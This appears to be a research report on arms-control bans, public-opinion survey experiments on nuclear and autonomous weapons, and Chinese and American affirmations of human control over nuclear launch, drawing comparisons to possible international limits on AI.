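Allies of nuclear-armed states matter most in this plan. Thirty-three "umbrella" states rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for defence. Many also take part in nuclear planning and exercises, and a few host another country's bombs. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bars its members from helping anyone with a prohibited activity, so a NATO member that joined would have to stop all of this.

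In October 2016 the United States warned its NATO allies, in a paper that later leaked, that a ban on nuclear weapons could interfere with nuclear planning and the movement of nuclear forces, and it urged them to vote against negotiations. In 2017 the US defence secretary, James Mattis, warned Sweden that signing the treaty could damage military cooperation. Sweden had voted for the text but decided in 2019 not to sign. In 2020 Washington wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty, calling this a strategic error and encouraging them to reverse it. These efforts suggest that the United States saw the treaty as a threat. No country under US nuclear protection has joined, so American pressure has so far been more effective than the treaty's.

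Germany, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia, all U.S. allies outside the nuclear ban treaty, sent observers to its members' first meeting in 2022. Germany and Norway stayed away from the third, in March 2025. Australia chose the deputy speaker of its lower house as its observer for the 2026 conference, according to the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki. Norwegian People's Aid finds that many states that rely on allies' nuclear weapons for protection have expanded their nuclear roles since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that talk of acquiring nuclear weapons has grown in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea.

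The TPNW has had a small effect on finance. In January 2018, six months after the vote, the Dutch pension fund ABP, one of the largest in the world, announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. But the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and the Dutch peace group PAX counted about 260 financial institutions still investing in or lending to such companies in 2024. Under 2025 European Commission guidance, a weapon counts as prohibited for the purposes of sustainable finance only if treaties that most EU members have joined forbid it. Landmines and cluster munitions qualify, but nuclear weapons do not, because Austria, Ireland and Malta are the only EU members in the TPNW.

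The nuclear powers' policies have moved away from the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On the day of the vote to adopt it, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". In 2018 they, Russia and China jointly denied that it could contribute to international law binding on everyone. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024.

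The number of warheads available for military use has also risen every year since its low of 9,272 in 2017, the year of the treaty vote. It reached 9,745 at the start of 2026, an increase of about 5 percent. The total, which includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, still fell slightly to 12,187. In March 2026 France announced its first increase in decades. It would be unfair to blame the treaty for an arms race with obvious other causes, but any stigma the treaty created was too weak to stop it.

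Supporters point to some more modest effects. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". TPNW members had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier, and campaigners credit them with changing the language, although Russia's threats over Ukraine were a more direct reason. At the end of the review conference, ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, said the meeting had already influenced nuclear powers, citing Britain's new inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expanded compensation law. Both changes help people harmed by nuclear weapons, but neither affects the weapons themselves. Survey experiments have also tested whether hearing about the treaty changes voters' views.

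### Does the ban weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, opponents say that the TPNW is divisive, could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty and may harden existing splits among governments. One specific worry is that the TPNW requires members without nuclear weapons to keep their existing safeguards but does not make all of them accept the stricter inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency developed in the 1990s. The treaty also does not name the authority that would verify a nuclear power's disarmament, though members may designate one later, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*.

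Supporters reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliges its members to pursue disarmament, and that the TPNW exists because the nuclear powers have not done so. They see the TPNW as a result of the split rather than its cause.

The timing of failed Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews mostly favours the TPNW's supporters. The 2015 review failed over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, two years before the TPNW existed. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement because of language about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its forces had occupied. Disputes also derailed the 2026 conference, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

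Members of the TPNW have not abandoned the older treaties either. At the end of 2025, the TPNW had 74 parties, and 73 of them also belonged to the other four major treaties on weapons of mass destruction, according to Norwegian People's Aid.

A harder objection is that the treaty puts more pressure on democracies than on their rivals. Campaigners can lobby the Dutch parliament, sue a British ministry or embarrass a Norwegian bank, but they can do little of this in Moscow or Beijing. If the treaty ever changed policy, it would probably do so first in democracies, and their rivals might keep their weapons. Supporters can answer that someone has to go first, but this is unlikely to persuade a government that fears Russia, and three-quarters of the states that oppose the treaty are in Europe.

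### What the landmine ban changed

Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) makes the main scholarly case that treaties can work without the major powers. Bower studied the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court, and argues that coalitions of lesser powers can create new standards of legitimate behaviour despite great-power resistance, and that even states that refuse to join may come to adjust what they do.

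The landmine treaty offers a good deal of evidence that a ban can build restraint without the major powers. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or keep the option. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with this fall in production, a virtual end to transfers and the destruction of more than 55 million mines. Through most of the 2010s, monitors confirmed new use by only a few governments in any year. Landmines were a common weapon before the treaty, so members made a real concession by giving them up.

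The record of the three major powers is uneven. Russia used mines in Chechnya and has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine. China has kept its stockpile but says it no longer exports mines. For many years the United States came close to complying with the ban, but its policy has changed with almost every president.

| Year | President | American policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | Clinton | Refuses the treaty, then aims to join by 2006 if alternatives exist |
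| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops that aim, but promises to give up mines that stay active indefinitely |
| 2014 | Obama | Ends purchases and limits use to the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Allows self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Restores Obama's limits |
| 2024 | Biden | Approves sending mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | The Pentagon reverses Biden's limits |

From the end of the Gulf War in 1991 until at least 2024, American forces are known to have used anti-personnel mines only once, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Even the looser policy of 2020 did not bring back mines that stay active indefinitely. This restraint looks like the kind of influence Bower describes.

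There are two reasons to be careful about crediting the treaty with American restraint. American forces in those years were mostly attacking, with control of the air, and had little reason to use mines, which mainly help defenders. Congress also banned mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the campaign against mines deserves some of the credit. When a partner badly needed defensive mines, Biden sent them. Human Rights Watch (2025) shows campaigners protesting against the decision at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia.

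### Narrow rules for the same weapons

Governments also negotiated narrower rules for landmines, which allows a rare direct comparison between the two strategies. In May 1996 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which include the United States, Russia and China, tightened an existing protocol to require that anti-personnel mines be detectable and that mines scattered by aircraft or artillery destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Campaigners thought this far too weak. Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October, and their ban treaty was ready within a year. The disappointing narrow rule did not end demand for a stronger one, and probably increased it.

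The narrow protocol may have affected China more than the ban did. Campaigners estimated that states outside the ban held about 160 million anti-personnel mines in 1999, and now put the figure below 50 million. Most of the drop comes from China, which campaigners once thought had 110 million and which later declared fewer than five million. The early estimate may have been badly wrong, but any Chinese reduction has at least as much to do with the protocol, which China joined and which made many of its old mines illegal to use, as with a ban it rejected. Russia also joined the protocol, with little visible effect on its conduct in Ukraine.

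With cluster munitions, the ban came before the narrower proposal. These weapons scatter many small bomblets, and unexploded ones can kill people for years. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and others supported a CCW protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States said this would apply to more than two million of its own weapons. About 50 governments, many of them parties to the ban, opposed the draft because it would have given legal cover to newer weapons, and the talks collapsed.

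The ban's defenders opposed a weaker draft rule to protect the stronger norm, in line with the objection that narrow rules legitimize whatever they omit. As a result, the major powers accepted no rule on these weapons, and the United States was free to send old ones abroad in 2023. It is uncertain whether the draft would have changed that, since governments could have postponed some of its requirements for years.

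### Cluster munitions in and out of the treaty

Members have complied well with the cluster munitions treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted the text in May 2008. By 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*.

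For some years the stigma against cluster munitions also seemed to affect countries outside the ban. Several member states made it illegal to invest in manufacturers. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making the weapons, said it would stop because the political climate had made export approvals hard to get. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped too.

The war in Ukraine reversed much of this. In February 2022 the White House said that Russian use of cluster munitions, if confirmed, could be a war crime. From July 2023 to October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of them to Ukraine. Biden called the first "a very difficult decision", and several allies in the treaty publicly disagreed with it. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, the need to explain the transfers shows that a norm existed, though it did not prevent them.

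Since then the justifications have mattered less. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026). In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) found new production in four countries, and a year later Human Rights Watch listed nine, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest totals since monitoring began.

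### The countries that left

Until 2025, the strongest evidence for the landmine and cluster munitions treaties was that members stayed in them. Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Before these withdrawals, the landmine treaty had 166 members, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025).

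The five governments that decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty all said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security situation, the United Nations reported. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. Of the six European NATO members that border Russia, only Norway has stayed in the treaty. Finland had joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, so it had kept a demanding commitment in peacetime.

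These exits are probably the best available test of whether such a norm lasts through a crisis, and among the states most exposed to Russia the norm mostly failed. This roughly fits Simmons and Hopkins's prediction that a commitment starts to matter when the temptation to break it arrives, except that here the reputation at stake was not enough. The legal form made some difference, because governments had to give six months' notice, debate the matter in parliament and explain themselves in public, which is more than an American president must do to change landmine policy.

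Ukraine's position is worse for the law. The treaty does not let a member's withdrawal take effect while that member is at war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor considers this unlawful and has found signs of new mine use by Ukraine. Russia, which invaded Ukraine, never accepted the ban and has mined a large part of Ukrainian territory. A rule that restrains only the victim of an invasion is hard to justify to that victim, and campaigners for other bans should expect the same difficulty.

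Most members have stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty, and the damage to it has not erased what it achieved. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). But mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people that year, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

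### Why mines were easier to stigmatize, and what AI shares

Campaigners against landmines could show people the harm, because mines went on maiming farmers and children long after the soldiers had left. Survivors spoke at conferences about what had happened to them. Campaigners for the nuclear ban have testimony at least as powerful from survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the test sites, but most people have never seen a nuclear weapon used and don't expect to.

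Military value probably mattered more. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study by military experts that questioned whether anti-personnel mines were worth their human cost, and retired American generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly supported a ban. Giving up mines made an army only slightly weaker, while a nuclear power that disarms gives up what it regards as the guarantee of its survival. The recent exits from the mine ban support this explanation, since the harm to civilians was the same in 2025 as in 1997, but mines had come to look more useful to Finland and Poland.

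Compliance with the mine ban was also easy to check, because inspectors can count and destroy mines. A country that gives up its mines gains cleaner land even if its neighbours keep theirs. Nuclear warheads can be counted too, but a country that disarms first gains no comparable benefit.

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Many, in peacetime | Few, mostly long ago | Hard to attribute | None yet |
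| Value to the holder | Modest | Seen as vital | High and growing | Potentially enormous |
| Outsiders can check compliance | Fairly well | Partly | Poorly | Perhaps, through data centres |
| Danger to the holder itself | Small | Retaliation | Moderate | Extreme, if campaigners are right |

On these features, AI mostly resembles nuclear weapons, and in some respects it is harder to ban. An autonomous weapon can look identical to one that a person controls, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other. Victims would struggle to prove that a machine chose them. A ban would also ask states to give up a technology that is becoming more useful every year, whereas the landmine campaign targeted a weapon that many generals no longer considered important.

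A ban on superintelligence would depend much less on shame than the weapons bans do if leaders came to share the campaigners' fear of it. AI companies may be more exposed to stigma than a missile contractor because they need to attract scarce researchers, private investors and ordinary customers. But Textron abandoned cluster munitions when they had become a minor and troublesome product, while the leading AI companies would be giving up their main business.

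## Survey experiments on nuclear use, the ban treaty and autonomous weapons

Whether a ban can shame the governments that reject it depends partly on what their citizens think, as does the claim that people now take the nuclear taboo for granted. Ordinary polls do not test either idea very well, because respondents seldom have to choose between a norm and something else they want. In a survey by UMass Amherst, 83 percent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area, but they did not have to weigh that view against any other goal.

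In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story, for example with and without a drawback to one of the choices, and give each version to a randomly chosen group. They then compare the groups' answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in every other way, so a difference in their answers measures the effect of what the researchers changed.

### Choosing a nuclear strike

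In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. Both strikes would kill the same number of civilians, and the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success. When the conventional strike was just as likely to work, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to 39 percent when the conventional strike's chance of success was 70 percent, and to just over half when it was 45 percent. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear that it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

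*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a survey scenario that put the dilemma of 1945 in the present. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same number that died at Pearl Harbor, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The president can order a march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city, which would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the bomb. When the bomb would kill 2 million, about 48 percent still preferred it.

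Another group read about a conventional bombardment that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 percent preferred it to the ground war. With the death toll held equal, making the weapon nuclear therefore reduced support by about 11 points. That is the experiment's best measure of aversion to the bomb itself, and it is an imprecise one. If each group had 150 people, which is probably about right, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be

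$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times 0.33}{150}+\frac{0.56\times 0.44}{150}}\approx 0.11$$

so the true effect could be close to zero or more than 20 points.

Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve of the strike if the president had already ordered it. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told a Harvard audience that about 60 percent would, and that approval was almost the same whether the strike killed 100,000 people or 2 million. Evidently, some people who would not choose a nuclear strike themselves would approve of one the president had ordered.

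*Kettles of Hawks*, a four-country survey experiment by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, found that a majority or near majority in each country would support using nuclear weapons when they worked better than conventional ones. Support fell as civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use, the French and Americans were about equally willing, and the British were consistently the least willing. Absolute prohibitions on nuclear use or on targeting civilians had little influence on people's answers.

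Public support for nuclear use may not depend much on which country carries out the strike. In experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and support for strikes by allies or partners was no lower than for strikes by their own government. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to worry about retaliation by the country attacked.

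### Changing the number of soldiers at risk

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent version of the Iran experiment. In autumn 2024 the researchers gave 2,957 Americans a story in which the United States was sure to win the ground war, and varied how many soldiers would die before it did. Half the respondents could choose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half could choose one that would kill 2 million.

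| Experiment | What the nuclear strike offered | Preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| *Atomic Aversion* | As likely to succeed as a conventional strike | 19% |
| | 90% chance of success against 45% | 51% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Saves 20,000 soldiers, kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| | Saves 20,000 soldiers, kills 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Slovic and colleagues | Ends an unpopular war, soldiers' deaths not mentioned, kills 100,000 civilians | 14% |
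| | Saves 40,000 soldiers, kills 100,000 civilians | 50% |
| | Saves 40,000 soldiers, kills 2 million civilians | 36% |

More than 20 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike even when only 100 soldiers were at risk. The smaller bomb would kill 100,000 people, or 1,000 civilians for each soldier saved. When fewer than 8,000 military deaths were expected, respondents' answers differed little between this bomb and one that would kill 2 million.

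The table is not evidence that Americans became more cautious between 2015 and 2024, because the two surveys sampled different groups. Sagan and Valentino used a representative sample, while Slovic and colleagues used paid volunteers from an online panel, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats and a higher share of graduates than the country as a whole.

The 2024 study also measured how punitive people were by asking whether they held eight views, such as support for the death penalty. The most punitive third were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as the least punitive third. Punitiveness accounted for most of the gap between the parties. Overall, 44 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats chose the smaller bomb, but among highly punitive people the figure was 47 percent in both parties. Women were more willing than men to use the bomb whenever the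 story mentioned soldiers' deaths, and less willing when it didn't.

Later in the survey, everyone chose again with both bombs on the list. Among people who had at first seen only the larger bomb, support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. The increase came from 169 people who switched from the ground war to the smaller bomb, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had seen the smaller bomb first, overall support hardly changed, going from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

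This result has some bearing on the objection that narrow rules legitimize what they leave out, since a norm against only the most destructive strikes might make smaller ones look reasonable by comparison. But these respondents compared two attacks and never read about a rule, and the effect appeared in only one of the two groups. The result applies more directly to officials who prepare options for a president, because adding a horrifying option to the list, or a slightly less horrifying one, may change which choice seems acceptable.

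### How much of a taboo the public has

These answers suggest that the public has not internalized the nuclear taboo. Many respondents weighed the bomb much like any other weapon. But about 70 percent of the answers in the 2024 study were for the ground war, although it would cost American lives. Some people who chose it said killing civilians was morally unacceptable whatever the military cost, and others feared that a nuclear strike would make other countries feel free to use their own weapons. Some Americans seem to hold something close to a taboo, but too few to rule out majority support for a strike when the benefits look large.

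What people know also affects their answers. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in two experiments that vivid information about what nuclear weapons do to a city reduced support for using them, as did an explicit risk of retaliation, according to World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* (2019), General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, worried that public outrage would make the weapon unusable, and in November 1945 he told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die.

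In 2025 Sagan and Valentino paired arguments for nuclear use with arguments against it, since people would hear both sides in a real debate. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that most messages had small effects, which the opposing argument largely cancelled. The exception was the warning that an American strike could encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which still reduced support after people heard the other side. Legal and moral arguments had much less effect.

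This fits Schelling's account of non-use as a convention better than it fits a strict taboo. A convention may still be strong, but it depends on the belief that others are keeping to it. If another state used a nuclear weapon first, the argument from precedent would be much weaker.

Fear may weaken the norm further. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* describes an Israeli experiment in which people reminded of their own mortality, as citizens would be in a nuclear crisis, were more likely to support a nuclear strike.

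### Officers, officials and members of parliament

The historical case for the taboo rests on what officials said to one another, so the public's answers can't refute it. Officials also seem to be more cautious than the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran the same kind of experiment on the American public and on military officers and strategists, who were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or cared a lot about nuclear weapons answered more like the officers. Reid Pauly also found that the officials and officers who played American war games from 1958 to 1972 were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in scenarios designed to tempt them.

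But public opinion can influence officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. Those who read that the public favoured a first nuclear strike on a country without nuclear weapons were significantly more willing to endorse one, and public support also affected whether they thought a leader would order it.

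These two findings leave the public's role uncertain. Informed officials might restrain an angry public, or an angry public might let a leader ignore those officials. The Iran scenario cannot settle this because it includes no general, senator or ally who speaks out against the strike. In an interview with Washington Monthly, one of the article's authors warned against applying the results to North Korea. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) argue more broadly that invented scenarios remove the real political stakes. They built their own experiment around Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons in the 2016 campaign, when voters' views of the policy and of the candidate were hard to separate.

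### Testing support for the ban treaty

Experiments on the TPNW test how easily the treaty's opponents can talk people out of supporting it. This is worth testing in countries whose governments reject the treaty, because citizens there are likely to hear the official objections as soon as the subject becomes important.

Japan, which suffered two nuclear attacks, is the clearest case of public support for the ban treaty in a country that relies on American nuclear weapons for protection. In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog found that about three-quarters of the public wanted Japan to join, and fewer than a fifth were opposed. Support was broad across nearly all parts of the population, though social pressure and arguments against the treaty could lower it.

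The same three researchers found American support easier to change. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) describes an experiment in which some respondents read official criticisms of the treaty, while others received "group cues", meaning information about what other people thought of it. Both could shift opinion, but official criticisms worked best, particularly those about security and about the treaty's design and its effect on existing institutions.

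The messages changed people's views of the treaty but had little effect on their existing opposition to nuclear weapons. A majority of Americans support eliminating the weapons eventually, but Herzog and colleagues conclude that majority backing for immediate disarmament is far from assured. A government can therefore defeat a ban in public debate without defending nuclear weapons, by agreeing with the aim and calling this particular treaty dangerous or badly designed. The United States has done roughly this. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reran and extended the study's analysis in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*.

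*Atomic Convictions* (2024) tested arguments about whether nuclear deterrence works and what disarmament would do. Such arguments can change people's beliefs, but they did not change preferences for deterrence or disarmament, so advocates who persuade people on the facts may still have to persuade them on policy.

The Japanese result is the more discouraging of the two for campaigners who hope to press the nuclear powers through their allies. Most Japanese already agreed with the campaigners, yet Japan has not joined the treaty. Either voters do not care enough about the treaty to change governments over it, or leaders think the American alliance matters more than public disapproval.

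None of this shows that the treaty has failed to stigmatize nuclear weapons. An experiment lasting a few minutes can measure how reading a paragraph changes an answer, but not the effect of twenty years of the treaty appearing in school lessons, bank policies and parliamentary debates.

### Autonomous weapons

Public opinion has an unusual legal role in the debate over autonomous weapons because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war. Under the clause, people not covered by a treaty remain under the protection of "the dictates of the public conscience". Campaigners argue that if most people find killing by machine abhorrent, such weapons may already be unlawful. Polls tend to show majorities against autonomous weapons.

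Michael Horowitz tested how firm that opposition was in two experiments on Americans, reported in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). In the first, support for developing American autonomous weapons was significantly higher among people who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. In the second, people were much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American forces.

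Accuracy has a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined three common objections to autonomous weapons: they make mistakes, nobody is clearly responsible for those mistakes, and a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity. Americans' attitudes depended strongly on whether they believed the weapon was more or less prone to error than a human-operated one. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more opposed.

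This is a problem for a campaign that relies on accidents, because the argument gets weaker as the machines improve. The argument from dignity doesn't depend on error rates, but it seems to persuade fewer people. Horowitz's results are also about ten years old and predate years of drone warfare in Ukraine, which might have made machines that choose targets seem more normal or more frightening. The basic finding about rivals is probably less dated, since it resembles what people say about most weapons.

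The finding about rivals has mixed implications for both strategies. A ban that the United States joined alone would be politically fragile, because opponents could point to Chinese or Russian weapons and expect voters to respond. But if a rival's weapons raise support for building one's own, a rival's credible restraint ought to lower it. Horowitz did not test this, and people may respond less to a rival's restraint than to its weapons, because a promise not to build something is less vivid.

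### Agreements to limit AI

Researchers seem to have done much less of this work on international limits to AI itself. Polls can show that people want governments to slow down or stop some kinds of AI, but they have the same weakness as the question about the legality of nuclear strikes.

A useful experiment would show randomly chosen groups the same proposed agreement and vary whether China had joined, whether inspectors could check data centres, and how much the agreement would reduce growth or access to new medicines. It would also include the criticism officials would certainly make, that the other side will cheat and win. If AI resembles the other two subjects, support should depend heavily on whether rivals take part, and this security argument should reduce it the most. Support for a unilateral halt should be the easiest to weaken, which fits ControlAI's decision to ask for conditional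 agreements.

Survey experiments on superintelligence might give a different result. In the nuclear and autonomous-weapon stories, the dangerous technology protects the respondent's own side and the victims are foreign, whereas campaigners say that superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. Respondents who accept this have no soldiers to save by going ahead, so weighing the consequences, which raises support for a nuclear strike, would here lead them to favour restraint. Those who don't accept it face the same trade-off as in the earlier stories. An experiment could separate the two responses by varying how likely a loss of control is in the story.

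### Objections to the weapon and objections to the harm

Most people judge nuclear and autonomous weapons by their consequences, such as whether the weapon works, whose lives it saves, how many civilians it kills and what others will do in return. Some objection to the weapon itself also appears, including the roughly 11 points in the Iran experiment and the people who would not use a nuclear bomb under any circumstances, but it is seldom large enough to decide the majority's view.

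Because the argument from precedent held up best, advocates of narrow norms have reason to justify a rule by the reciprocity it protects. Advocates of bans need an absolute prohibition to survive cases where breaking it looks useful. They can try to change what people expect the consequences to be, as Koch and Wells did with information about nuclear effects, though Slovic and colleagues found that people struggle to respond in proportion to very large numbers of deaths.

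The experiments are weakest as guides to what a leader would do. Respondents don't deal with allies or advisers, and they know that nobody will die because of their answer. In the 2024 scenario, the researchers also stipulated that a nuclear strike would reliably end the war and cut American losses to zero, which no general could promise a real president. A leader who doubted that promise might refuse a strike they would choose in a survey.

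The experiments also show little about change over decades. The first came more than sixty years after Hiroshima, and differences in samples and scenarios make it hard to compare even 2013 with 2024. If the public's aversion to nuclear use is weak now, it may have been stronger in the 1980s, or it may always have been weak while officials held the norm.

Most of the respondents also live in democracies, and a large share are American. Scholars have surveyed people in Russia and China about nuclear weapons, but respondents there may be wary of telling a stranger that they disagree with their government. It is also unclear how far their views would constrain Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping.

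## Human control over nuclear launch and major military action

China and the United States have endorsed, at least in words, the rule that a human, not AI, must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping affirmed it with Joe Biden in November 2024 and, according to the US Treasury secretary, agreed to something broader with Donald Trump two years later. Between those meetings, the UN General Assembly tried to make the rule stricter, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

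### One sentence in Lima

According to one sentence in the White House readout from Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The sentence doesn't mention AI, but it falls between one about AI safety in general and one about prudence in developing military AI, so its subject was clear enough. Read literally, it would also cover an automatic launch system without AI, such as a simpler version of the Soviet Dead Hand. However, it covers only the decision itself.

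Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made this statement before. According to the White House transcript, he said that "you need to start somewhere" and then build up from basic principles. Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. His long-term worry was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He declined to predict further steps and had received no assurances that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

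So the American official who presented the affirmation did not claim that it stopped either side from doing something it was about to do.

The Lima statement was still a change for China, which had declined to endorse a similar line two months earlier at the Seoul summit on military AI. When reporters asked why China had changed its position, Sullivan told them to ask Beijing. He said only that the two sides had not had this agreement when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, a year earlier, and now they did. One plausible reason is that the Seoul document covered much more than nuclear weapons and came from a summit China had not organized, whereas in Lima Xi could affirm a single sentence as the American president's equal. China is also secretive about its nuclear forces, and the Lima sentence did not require it to report anything about them.

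### Broader promises that came first

The United States, Britain and France had promised more than this in 2022. The British and French wording, which the General Assembly later quoted, commits them to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the promise to the reports from warning systems and advisers that a president relies on, so it affects far more of a military's computers than a promise about the decision alone would.

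The Biden administration wrote the same idea into its rules on 24 October 2024, three weeks before Lima. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes a framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could not get a waiver from this prohibition, though they could apply for waivers from many of the framework's other safeguards. That December, Congress also backed human action in nuclear launch, in a statement of policy within the annual defence act.

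In Lima, the United States agreed to a weaker restriction than the one it had already imposed on itself. The commitment was newer for China, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changed any Chinese system or plan.

### What a human decision depends on

Nuclear command and control includes situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands, according to RSIS, an international affairs school in Singapore. The Lima affirmation applies to decision-making, but AI in any of the other parts can affect what the decision-maker believes. RSIS points out that little real data exists to train or test such systems, that an enemy could corrupt that data, and that people under pressure may defer to a recommendation because it looks objective.

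A small calculation shows how a human can keep the decision and still be badly placed to make it. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system catches 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 days. (These numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret.) When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

$$\frac{0.99\times 10^{-6}}{0.99\times 10^{-6}+10^{-5}}\approx 0.09$$

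or about 9 percent. A commander who knows this will wait for more evidence. One who has been told that the system is 99 percent accurate may not.

If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 50 percent. Nuclear-armed states have this kind of benefit in mind when they object to blanket warnings about AI. But commanders will also be more willing to act on an alarm they trust. If they become more than ten times as likely to launch when it sounds, mistaken launches become more likely overall, even though a human makes every decision.

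The affirmation does not settle any of this. It does not define control or provide for inspections or further talks. It also leaves unclear whether a leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis would have broken the rule or exercised control in advance.

### The vote on resolution 80/23

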